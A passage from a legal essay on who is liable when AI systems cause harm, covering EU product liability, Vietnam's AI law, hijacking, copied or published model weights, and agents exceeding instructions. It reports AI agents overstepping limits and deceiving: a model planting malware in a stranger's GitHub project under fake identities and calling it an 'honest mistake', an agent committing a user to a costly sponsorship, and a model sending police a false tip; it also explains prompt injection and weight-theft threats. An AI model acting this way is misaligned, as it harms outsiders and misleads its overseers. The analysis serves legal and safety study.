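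Joint liability of this kind avoids Bertolini's problem by making people liable for the role they have, whatever went wrong. But a developer may have to pay for a mistake that only the operator could have avoided, and then has to prove this to get its money back. The roles can also overlap. The restaurant owner only subscribes to the purchasing agent, so the agent's owner is probably the company that sells it, and either could be its operator. The host is not on the list unless it also counts as an operator.

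### The manufacturer's control over software

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 but has adopted none of the proposals for strict operator liability. The revised directive treats software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

The directive also changes how long a manufacturer remains responsible. Under the 1985 version, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This made sense for products like kettles, which the manufacturer cannot alter after sale. The revised directive removes that defence if the defect comes from any of these causes within the "manufacturer's control": software or an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification.

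A manufacturer has this control if it supplies an update or a component itself, if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so, or if it is able to supply updates, even if it does not. A developer that knows its agent breaks into websites, and could correct this but does not, may therefore be liable as if it had supplied a faulty update. But if the developer supplies a correction and the customer does not install it, the resulting defect may be outside the developer's control.

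This definition makes control over updates much like the French custody of the structure, extended over time. The manufacturer only needs the power to change the product itself, even if it doesn't decide who uses the product or for what purpose and can't stop it at a given moment. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control, for example by retraining a downloaded model to ignore its safety limits, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

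In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended that producers be liable for later defects for as long as they control updates. It also wanted to abolish the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Bertolini notes that the revised directive keeps this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI models, which sometimes behave dangerously in ways nobody expected. But the relevant time now includes the period when the product is within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that still controls its model cannot rely on what was unknown at launch if researchers discovered the problem a year later.

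The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributes to the damage by exploiting a flaw in the product. The victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and cybersecurity requirements are part of that test. A successful attack does not by itself prove a defect. If the product was defective, the manufacturer owes the victim the full sum and must bring its own claim against the attacker.

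The Parliament's 2020 proposal would have put a similar burden on operators. According to Bertolini, the operator of a system outside the high-risk list would have had to pay for damage caused by a third party who interfered with it, if the third party could not be found or had no money. The operator's liability would have depended on whether the third party could be made to pay, rather than on whether the product was defective, as under the directive.

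### Why the directive does not help the wholesaler

The wholesaler has no claim under the revised directive, however defective the agent was. Only human beings can claim, not companies, and the directive excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes. So a self-employed fishmonger would also get nothing for fish he kept only to sell.

If the agent's commands also caused a refrigerant gas leak that injured a night watchman, he could claim against the company that sold the agent and, if the model was a defective component, against the developer. Both would be jointly and severally liable. A court could presume that the agent was defective if it obviously malfunctioned during normal use. The watchman might also have a claim against the maker of the wholesaler's own software, because the agent got in through a flaw in it. That company was not part of the agent's supply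 chain, but it could still be liable in full if the flaw made its software defective.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A model released in 2025 could later come under the new rules, because an update that substantially modifies a product can count as placing a new product on the market.

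Bertolini doubts that the new version of the directive will produce many more successful claims than the old one. Claims still depend on there being a defect, and litigation remains expensive. New rules on disclosing evidence and presuming defects may help, but Bertolini points out that they largely copy what some national courts were already doing. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, which can be most of the loss in accidents involving expensive machines.

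The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault claims easier. Its two main tools, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), were court orders requiring companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage, and a rebuttable presumption about causation in victims' favour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that it later did so.

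The wholesaler could have used the AI Liability Directive, since it was not limited to human victims, but would have gained little from it. The purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. The presumption would have covered only the link between a defendant's fault and what the agent did, so the wholesaler would still have had to prove the fault. Bertolini thought the proposal so complex that judges would have preferred familiar national rules, and recommended rewriting it as a strict liability law for high-risk systems. Because the proposal was withdrawn, claims like the wholesaler's fall under each member state's law. Bertolini expects those laws to diverge and become steadily harder to harmonise.

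### Who ends up paying for the fish?

Whoever pays the victim can usually try to recover some of the money from others. In one case before France's Cour de cassation, for example, a shop worker injured by an exploding cider bottle sued the cider's supplier, which in turn sought an indemnity. The rule on who pays first therefore determines who takes on the cost and risk of a second lawsuit, but not who ultimately bears the loss.

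Suppose the wholesaler lost fish worth €100,000, and a court dividing the loss would attribute 50% to the developer, 40% to the deployer that sold the agent, 10% to the restaurant and nothing to the host. The restaurant has no money and no insurance. Suppose also that each strict-liability proposal covers purchasing agents, although most of the proposals probably would not. The table shows what would happen if no contract changed these shares.

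| Rule | Whom the wholesaler sues first | What the wholesaler receives | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group: the operator with more control | The deployer, if the court finds that it has more control | €100,000 | Deployer €50,000, developer €50,000 |
| European Parliament, 2020: all operators jointly | Any operator, for example the deployer | €100,000 | Deployer €50,000, developer €50,000 |
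| CIS model law: owner, developer and operator jointly | Any of them, for example the developer | €100,000 | Developer €60,000, deployer €40,000 |
| Bertolini: a single operator, if that is the restaurant | The restaurant | Nothing | Wholesaler €100,000 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nothing | Wholesaler €100,000 |

In the first three rows, whoever pays first also bears the restaurant's missing €10,000, though some legal systems would spread it among the remaining debtors. The Expert Group's rule carries a risk not shown in the table, since the wholesaler loses its case against the deployer and has to start again if the court decides that the developer had more control.

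Insurance would change the result in the fourth row. If the restaurant had a policy covering the agent, the wholesaler would receive €100,000, and the insurer could try to recover €90,000 from the deployer and developer. The Expert Group's idea of a commercial and technological unit would make that easier. Members of the unit would be jointly liable for their combined share in recourse claims too, so the insurer could demand the full €90,000 from the deployer alone. Under a single-operator rule without compulsory insurance, the victim's compensation depends on whether the operator can pay.

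Contracts can also shift the loss. If the developer's terms limit its liability to the deployer, including for recourse claims, to one year's fees of €12,000, a deployer that has paid the wholesaler recovers €12,000 instead of €50,000. Small companies that build on a large developer's model can rarely negotiate such terms. Joint liability protects the wholesaler from this limit because the contract does not bind the wholesaler, which can claim directly from the developer.

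The wholesaler also has to find its defendant. The network addresses in its records lead to the host. The host can identify the deployer whose software was running on its computers, and the deployer can identify the restaurant. Under joint liability, the wholesaler can stop at the first liable company that can pay, which will often be the deployer. If the restaurant is the only liable operator, the wholesaler has to identify the restaurant, with the help of companies that have no duty to keep the records.

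## Who answers when an AI system is hijacked or its weights are copied?

The developer, deployer, host and restaurant owner all had a legitimate part in running the purchasing agent. Outsiders can also get hold of an AI system, in ways that only partly resemble stealing a car. An intruder may take over the agent while it still runs on the host's computers. A thief may copy the model weights and run them elsewhere, while the developer's copy keeps working. Or the developer may publish the weights, so that anyone can lawfully download them.

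### Vietnam's rule for hijacked systems

Article 29 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 March 2026, expressly mentions hijacking. The law defines providers and deployers much as the EU's AI Act does, so the restaurant in the fish case would be the deployer.

The first clause of Article 29 requires anyone who violates the law and causes damage to pay compensation under ordinary civil law. One example would be a company that skipped a compulsory safety assessment.

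The second clause covers high-risk systems that cause damage even though people have managed and used them as the regulations require. Suppose a hospital follows every rule when it uses an AI system to set the doses of an infusion pump, but the system gives a patient far too much of a drug. The hospital must compensate the patient even though it was not at fault. It can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to it. According to a commentary in Conventus Law, a legal publication, developers are not automatically liable without fault, a contract or another legal basis. Hospitals therefore need good indemnity clauses and insurance, which the law encourages but does not require.

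Under the third clause, the hospital does not have to pay if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage. It is also excused in cases of force majeure or emergency, unless another law provides otherwise.

Under the fourth clause, a third party who breaks into an AI system, hijacks it or illegally interferes with it must pay for the damage. A deployer or provider whose fault allowed this to happen is jointly liable. The civil code already assigns liability this way for stolen dangerous sources, but the fourth clause covers AI systems at every level of risk, so it would apply to the purchasing agent too. The fifth clause only requires the government to work out the administrative penalties.

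The fourth clause does not make clear whether it replaces the second when someone hijacks a high-risk system. If it does, the hospital pays when its system fails by itself, but an innocent hospital pays nothing when an intruder causes the same overdose. That is probably the better reading, since it is hard to describe a hijacked system as being used in accordance with the regulations. But that reading gives the hospital a reason to blame an intruder for every unexplained failure, and Article 29 does not specify who has to prove that there was one.

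The patient would also have to show that the hospital or the provider was at fault. Other parts of the law help to define fault. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep them secure and make sure that people can intervene, and everyone from the developer to the user must detect and fix dangerous incidents in time. Proving a breach is harder, because providers must give their operating logs to the authorities but don't have to give them to victims. The patient may therefore have to rely on a government inspection, since inspectors can demand the logs to establish who was responsible and must publish their conclusions.

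The fourth clause leaves out the developer and the host, which matters when an attack exploits the model itself. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. "Illegally interferes" is probably broad enough to cover this, even though the attacker never entered anyone's computer. But if the developer could have made the model more resistant, the victim would have to rely on the first clause or on general civil law to hold the developer liable.

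### Is a hacker using the car?

German lawyers have discussed a similar problem with driverless cars. Under the Road Traffic Act, a person who uses a car without authorisation is liable instead of its keeper, provided the keeper was not at fault. In *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, which covers the law as it stood in August 2023, Schwartz (2025) asks whether that rule applies to a hacker who has never touched the car.

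A car's keeper usually cannot avoid liability by calling a hacking attack force majeure. Force majeure has to be extraordinary, and Schwartz expects attacks on cars to become common. In 2015 the security researchers Miller and Valasek described taking over a car remotely and steering it into a ditch. A unique act of sabotage against a radio mast might qualify, but even then a well-designed car should detect the lost signal and enter a safe state. The keeper also has to show that even the utmost care would not have prevented the accident. That care includes installing security updates promptly, and it may mean leaving the car in the garage if it has a publicly known flaw that no update fixes.

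The rule on unauthorised use is more promising for the keeper. German courts define a user more broadly than a driver, as someone who sets the vehicle moving for their own purposes and has the kind of power over it that a keeper normally has. Schwartz concludes that a hacker can meet this definition remotely. The keeper of a driverless car does not have to be in it either, for instance when it parks itself.

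Schwartz treats it as sabotage when a hacker only switches the engine off at speed or leaves the car driving out of control, because the hacker is not using the car as transport. The keeper is still liable to the victim of sabotage, but someone hit by a hacker who wanted the car for his own journey may have to find the hacker and claim from him. Vietnam's fourth clause makes no such distinction, because it covers any illegal interference.

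German writers disagree about whether a car's keeper stays liable when a hacker takes over during a journey. Hammel argues that the keeper should, because the keeper willingly started the trip and the hacker only took over an existing danger. Schwartz replies that a hacker who steers the car creates a new danger, just as if he had started a parked one. Schwartz makes an exception for a hacker who takes over the steering but leaves the purpose of the trip unchanged.

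Hammel and Schwartz also disagree about fault. Hammel thinks the keeper is at fault just for putting such a car on the road. Schwartz objects that every keeper would then be liable for every hack, and the rule on unauthorised use would never protect anyone. He would ask whether the keeper protected passwords and installed updates. In his view, the keeper would also be responsible for a careless technical supervisor, who monitors the car from outside, but the manufacturer is responsible for gaps in its software. Schwartz's reading fits the statute's wording better, because it refers to fault in making the unauthorised use possible.

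It leaves victims in a weak position, though, as Schwartz acknowledges. A joyrider is often still at the scene of the accident, whereas a hacker may be on another continent. European Union law requires insurance for the liability that vehicles cause, and Schwartz warns that this gap might breach it. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, pointed out the problem, but the federal government saw no need to change the law. Wagner answers that victims can claim from the manufacturer, though such a claim requires a defect. Schwartz (2021), in *Virtuelle Schwarzfahrer*, expected keepers to escape liability only in rare cases, but left open whether their insurers or the national compensation fund would then have to pay.

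The line between using and sabotaging a system is harder to draw when the system is an AI agent. Suppose an intruder gets the restaurant's agent to copy the wholesaler's customer list while it continues to shop for fish. The agent is then doing one task for the intruder and another for the restaurant in the same session. A car can go to only one destination at a time, so German courts have not had to decide who is using it when both the keeper and a hacker benefit.

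A hijacking also takes less control from the owner than a theft does. After the theft in Nancy, Dr Franck could neither direct his car nor stop it. When someone hijacks an AI system, the owner loses control over its use, but the host can usually still switch it off. A court applying *Franck* could therefore hold that custody never fully passed to the intruder. Or it could hold the owner liable only for harm after the owner should have noticed the intrusion, which seems fairer to an owner who reacts quickly. In Vietnam, a victim could try to hold an owner who noticed too late liable under the duty to detect incidents in time.

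### Copying leaves the original where it was

Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights onto rented computers and uses the model to shut down a factory. The developer's own copy continues to answer customers' questions. The developer may not learn of the theft for months, because nothing is missing.

The result depends on whether a court treats the model as one thing or each copy as a separate thing. If each copy is separate, the developer never possessed the one that shut down the factory, so it would not need a defence based on theft. If the model is one thing wherever it runs, the developer still has use, direction and control of it, and so does the thief. The developer might then be a custodian of every stolen copy, including those it cannot stop.

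Treating each copy separately is more convincing if possession depends on control, since the developer can't decide what the thief's copy does. But this approach also means the developer isn't strictly liable for that copy, even if it left the weights on an open server.

Some theft rules fit copying better than others. In Russia, the possessor has to prove that others unlawfully took the source from him, and a developer that still has its model would struggle to prove this if a court treated the model as one thing. The rules in Vietnam's civil code and Article 1242 of China's apply when somebody unlawfully possesses the dangerous thing, even if the owner has lost nothing, and the owner's liability depends on whether he is to blame. Article 1242 would require the developer to prove that it took a high degree of care. But the Chinese code's examples of highly dangerous objects include explosives,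 poisons and radioactive materials, so a court would have to interpret the term very broadly to include a file.

Another approach would follow the Paris Convention, which bases liability for stolen nuclear fuel on the installation the fuel came from. A similar rule for weights would make the developer liable for every copy derived from its weights. This would be simple for victims, as long as they could identify the model. But a thief can retrain a model or combine it with others, and after enough changes it becomes unclear whose model it is.

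Copying also lets many people possess the model at once. If the thief sells it to five gangs, each controls its own copy, and the factory has to find out which gang attacked it. There is little reason to make the other four help pay for the damage, since they did nothing to the factory. Recovering a stolen copy, unlike recovering a stolen car, does not end the danger, because the developer can never be sure that it has found every copy.

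### Can anyone possess a file?

All of this assumes that a person can possess a copy of some weights, which is doubtful in English law. In *Your Response v Datateam Business Media* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database fell out with the publisher over fees and refused it access until it paid. A garage can keep a car until the customer pays for repairs, because the garage possesses the car. The Court of Appeal held that the database manager had no such right, even though it had practical control over the data, because English law reserves possession for tangible objects.

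English criminal law does not treat copying information as ordinary theft either. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student got hold of an exam paper in advance, intending to read it and return it. The court held that he had not stolen the information, because it was not property under the law of theft.

Yet criminal courts accept that a person can possess a file when a statute makes possessing it an offence. In *R v Porter* (2006), a case about illegal images, the Court of Appeal held that the defendant no longer possessed files he had deleted and could not recover. The judges looked for custody or control, and a person who cannot retrieve a file has neither. Under this approach, someone who held an encrypted copy of a model's weights without the key would not possess the weights.

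English law traditionally divided personal property into things a person can physically possess, such as a car, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a digital thing can be property even if it is neither. Parliament mainly had crypto-tokens in mind and left the courts to decide which other things qualify. The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, emphasised that one person's use of a token prevents others from using it. Ordinary files do not have this feature, so if a thief copies an AI system's weights, the operator can still use the originals. The Act also does not provide that anyone can possess a digital thing.

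A court could ask who possesses the hardware instead, but this only helps when the weights are on a device that someone clearly possesses. Ramakrishnan, for example, quotes a press report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed security, brought one model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. A thief who runs stolen weights on rented computers doesn't possess the hardware, and the company that owns it may not know what is running on it.

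French custody and the German idea of a keeper are easier to apply to files because they depend on power over the thing's use, which is close to the "practical control" that the English judges distinguished from possession. A legislature that wanted strict liability for dangerous models could likewise define the possessor as whoever can run the weights and decide what they are used for. That definition would include the thief but not a customer who only sends questions to a hosted model, and probably not a host that follows its client's instructions.

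### How well a developer has to guard its weights

If strict liability does not apply to the developer, the victim has to show that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan explains that American product liability law would not help someone harmed by a stolen model, because it covers products that a company has sold or distributed. Negligence law does apply, though courts are sometimes reluctant to hold a company liable for a criminal's actions. They are less reluctant when the criminal stole something dangerous from the company and the harm was severe and easy to foresee.

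Ramakrishnan's main example is *United States v. Stevens*, decided by the Florida Supreme Court in 2008. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after someone mailed letters containing anthrax, and his widow claimed that the bacteria came from a government laboratory. The court held that a laboratory with anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Anthrax is unusually comparable to model weights because a thief can grow more from a tiny sample, and the laboratory may not notice that any is missing.

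Ramakrishnan would apply the same duty when a developer lets others hold its weights. If the developer gives a copy to an outside testing firm without properly vetting the firm, and a criminal employee there steals the copy, the developer may be liable for the harm.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in 2024 on how developers could protect their weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking and defines five security levels (SL):

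| Level | Attackers the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority |

The leading developers seem to be around the middle of this scale. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, as companies do not publish their level. Google DeepMind's safety framework has listed levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but only as recommendations.

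A developer at SL3 could argue that it was as careful as its competitors. American courts treat this as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

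Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost a developer $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 1%. If a theft would cause $20 billion of harm on average, SL4 prevents $600 million of expected harm a year, and a careful developer would pay for it. If the model is less dangerous and a theft would cause $5 billion of harm, SL4 prevents only $150 million, and SL3 is enough. The required level therefore depends on what the model can do, and a single standard for all weights would be a mistake.

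Developers already have a commercial reason to protect weights that competitors want. That reason weakens when a better model replaces the old one, but the old one may remain just as dangerous. Liability matters most for these older models, which a company might otherwise leave on a poorly guarded server.

Some precautions are easy. RAND notes that a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, whereas its research ideas are spread among documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer that let dozens of employees keep copies on their laptops would find it hard to defend itself, whatever security level it was held to. A regulator could also set the standard in advance. Another RAND report examines how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, as a guide to doing the same for AI. A binding standard would give victims a definite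 rule to cite. It would also help honest developers, because without one a court might treat the theft itself as evidence of bad security.

A developer may meet any reasonable standard of care and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Anyone harmed by the stolen system would then have no negligence claim against the developer, and foreign states are often immune from lawsuits. A rule like China's Article 1242 would not help either if the developer could prove it had taken a high degree of care.

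### Thefts and leaks so far

Model weights have already leaked from several companies. In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which offers AI writing and image tools, and its image models soon circulated online. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models.

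Two of these three cases began with people who had lawful access, so they resemble a courier misusing the firm's van more than the theft of Dr Franck's car. German law holds the firm strictly liable for harm such a courier causes with the van, and a similar rule for weights would have made Meta liable for harm done by a researcher who misused his copy. It is less clear that the rule would extend to strangers who downloaded the model after the leak.

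More recent incidents show how hard it can be to tell what an intruder has obtained. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports on two attacks on Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the second, criminals reached the company's research machines by breaking into a cloud provider that hosted them. They gained access to customer data, datasets and "other AI-related data", a phrase too broad to establish that they took any weights. If they did, the weights might belong to a customer that had never heard of the cloud provider.

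An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 was closer to hijacking than to copying. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They could use the model, but that does not mean they had a copy of it. Anthropic still held the weights and could block them. A developer cannot block a thief who has his own copy, because he does not depend on the developer's servers.

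Many complaints of "theft" concern a different practice called distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six firms based in China had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Just Security quotes the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, who calls it "theft via distillation" and thinks it partly explains China's rapid progress.

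The new model has its own weights, though, and the company that trained it decides how people may use it, so that company is its developer under any ordinary test. If the new model harms a stranger, it would be odd to hold the American developer strictly liable for a system it neither built nor held. The victim could conceivably sue the American developer for negligently failing to stop the questioning, but would have to prove that the distilled abilities caused the harm.

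### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on any of the theft rules, because it gave up control deliberately and nobody took anything from it unlawfully. But it has not abandoned the model, since it keeps its own copy, usually keeps the copyright, and licenses others to use their copies.

Under most tests of possession, the person who downloads a copy of the model is its possessor. In Russia, the licence could serve as that person's lawful ground. In Germany, that person would be using the model on his own account. The publisher would not remain the keeper under the last-keeper rule, because that rule applies only until somebody else becomes the keeper.

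The French idea of custody of the structure gives victims a better argument. In the oxygen cylinder case, the owner remained liable because the carrier had not gained every means of preventing the harm. Someone who downloads a model can switch it off or restrict it, but may be unable to find a dangerous tendency hidden in billions of weights. The argument's weakness is that the cylinder's manufacturer still supervised its containers, whereas a publisher doesn't supervise downloaded copies and can't make anyone install a corrected version.

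Under Vietnam's Article 29, a business that downloads a model and uses it in a high-risk system must compensate victims as the deployer. It can recover from the developer only under an agreement, and the licences for published weights typically exclude all liability, so the business bears the whole loss, though it could try to prove that the developer broke the law. Those licence terms do not bind an injured third party.

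Whether American product liability applies to a published model depends on why the developer published it. Ramakrishnan thinks liability arguably applies if the company sought a commercial advantage, such as more demand for another product it sells. It almost certainly doesn't apply if the developer had no commercial motive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive draws a similar line by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

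Negligence law still applies to both kinds of publisher, unless judges make an exception for open release as a matter of policy. The publisher has to take care before releasing the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterwards. If anyone with modest skills could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, a careful developer would test versions altered in this way as well as the original, and might first give access to a small group. If the tests showed that the model could help an amateur cause a disaster, publishing it could be negligent however useful it was to everyone else.

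Even a careless publisher may defeat a claim on causation if equally capable weights were already available. The person who did the harm could have used those instead, so the victim would struggle to show that this release made a difference. The first company to publish a dangerous capability therefore takes a larger legal risk than those that publish it later.

This puts a developer that keeps its model on its own servers at a disadvantage. It has to watch for misuse and correct faults for as long as it offers the service, and it may be liable if it fails to do so. A publisher loses practical control over downloaded copies on the day of release. The last-keeper rule exists partly to stop owners from escaping liability by abandoning dangerous things. It would be harsh to treat publishers in quite the same way, because abandoning a dangerous animal benefits no one, while free models greatly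 benefit researchers and small businesses, though those benefits don't help the person a published model injures.

The difficulty is greatest when a private individual downloads the model. Vietnam's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use. If a hobbyist runs a published model at home and it damages a stranger's property, the second clause of Article 29 does not apply to the hobbyist. The stranger has to prove that either the hobbyist, who may have no money, or the developer, which tested the model years earlier, was at fault.

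## Who answers when an AI agent exceeds its instructions?

The purchasing agent broke into the wholesaler's system while shopping for the restaurant owner, though nobody had asked it to break in. No intruder had tampered with the agent. The owner could still have told it to stop, and the deployer could have shut it down.

An agent can exceed its instructions whenever they name a goal and leave the steps open. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or when the agent has to ask first. *Acting with AI* describes a real case from early 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to paying 24,000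 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He couldn't afford that, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

A list of forbidden steps can leave gaps. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

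### Why the possessor stays the same

Suppose a restaurant chain runs its own purchasing agent on its own computers, so there is no need yet to choose between a user and a deployer. If the agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into a wholesaler's system, the chain is still its possessor under every test based on control over use. It meets the Russian test because it has a lawful ground for possessing the agent and is using it at the time. It meets the French test because it decides what the agent is for and can give it new instructions, and the German test because it runs the agent on its own account and pays for it.

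The exceptions for theft do not free anyone in the chain from liability, because they require another person to have taken or used the thing. An agent is not a person, so it can't take itself from its possessor. Even a human's wrongdoing would not always free those in the chain. For example, a German firm stays strictly liable when its courier takes the van to a party without permission.

The tests require control over an agent's use, not its behaviour, so the chain could not show that it lacked control merely by arguing that it could neither foresee nor direct the act. Trichard had custody of his car while he was unconscious, and keepers are liable for animals that act unpredictably. Still, if the chain had no influence at all over what its agent did, its control over use would be only nominal. A British test in July 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence of how much influence operators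 have.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how well seven models could hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network, and AISI ran the challenge 122 times. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

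Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and concluded that it should plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project it picked belonged to developers unconnected to the test.

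Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human, and created a second fake person to vouch for the change. An outside developer warned the maintainers after testing other code the model had uploaded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problems an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never accepted the change.

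AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It stresses that the agent used internet access AISI had given it, and so did not escape from its test environment. The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

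### Could anyone have foreseen or directed the attack?

AISI and Anthropic both replayed the attack in simulations to see what would have stopped it. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started from a summary of the model's work from just before the attack. The software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with such a summary because a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue.

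Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly whether the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, about four additions were enough for it to say yes more than half the time. When they also added a section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Bot Mutiny reports replays by Anthropic that suggest timing also matters. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic hypothesizes that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

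An operator can therefore influence an agent a good deal through its instructions, but can't depend on them. According to XenoSpectrum, in 7 of 10 real runs with the faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the route that the instructions had put off limits. Decisions about the agent's tools and surroundings are more reliable. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the maintainers. AISI decided to allow that access and to switch off the filters, and both are decisions about use.

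Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely the operator had to foresee it. AISI did not expect an agent to invent people to vouch for malware, but a court might not require that much detail. In the American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken coastguard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, flooding and partly sinking the dock. The court held the government liable because it was foreseeable that crew members crossing the dock would cause some kind of damage, even though nobody could have predicted this particular act. *Acting with AI* cites a similar argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if each one comes as a surprise.

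People who run such agents today have more specific warning. Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The rate was 8% or less for the other six models, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

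An attack can be foreseeable even if testing found none. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which, if the runs were independent, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A company that gave it 10,000 similar challenges could face as many as 100 attempts, though the rate for ordinary office work is probably far lower. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot tell.

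*Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between a user and a developer. This is a problem for negligence law, but not for a victim's claim under strict liability.

A better argument for the operator is that it seems unfair to make someone pay after they have taken every precaution. But this is an argument against strict liability itself, and it doesn't show that somebody else possessed the agent. It applies equally to the owner of a well-maintained car whose tyre bursts.

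### Who would have possessed Mythos 5?

If the maintainers had accepted the malicious code and it had wrecked machines in a factory that used their software, AISI would have counted as the possessor under the Russian, French and German tests, assuming those countries' strict-liability rules covered the agent. AISI set the task, gave the agent internet access, ran it in its own research environment for its own purposes and could stop it. The English definition of a keeper fits less well, because AISI did not own the model and English courts doubt that anyone can possess software.

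The factory could use the French idea of custody of the structure to argue against Anthropic, which trained the model and presumably created the tendency that caused the damage. Test results support this argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. All the models had internet access and none had cyber filters, so much of the difference probably comes from the models themselves.

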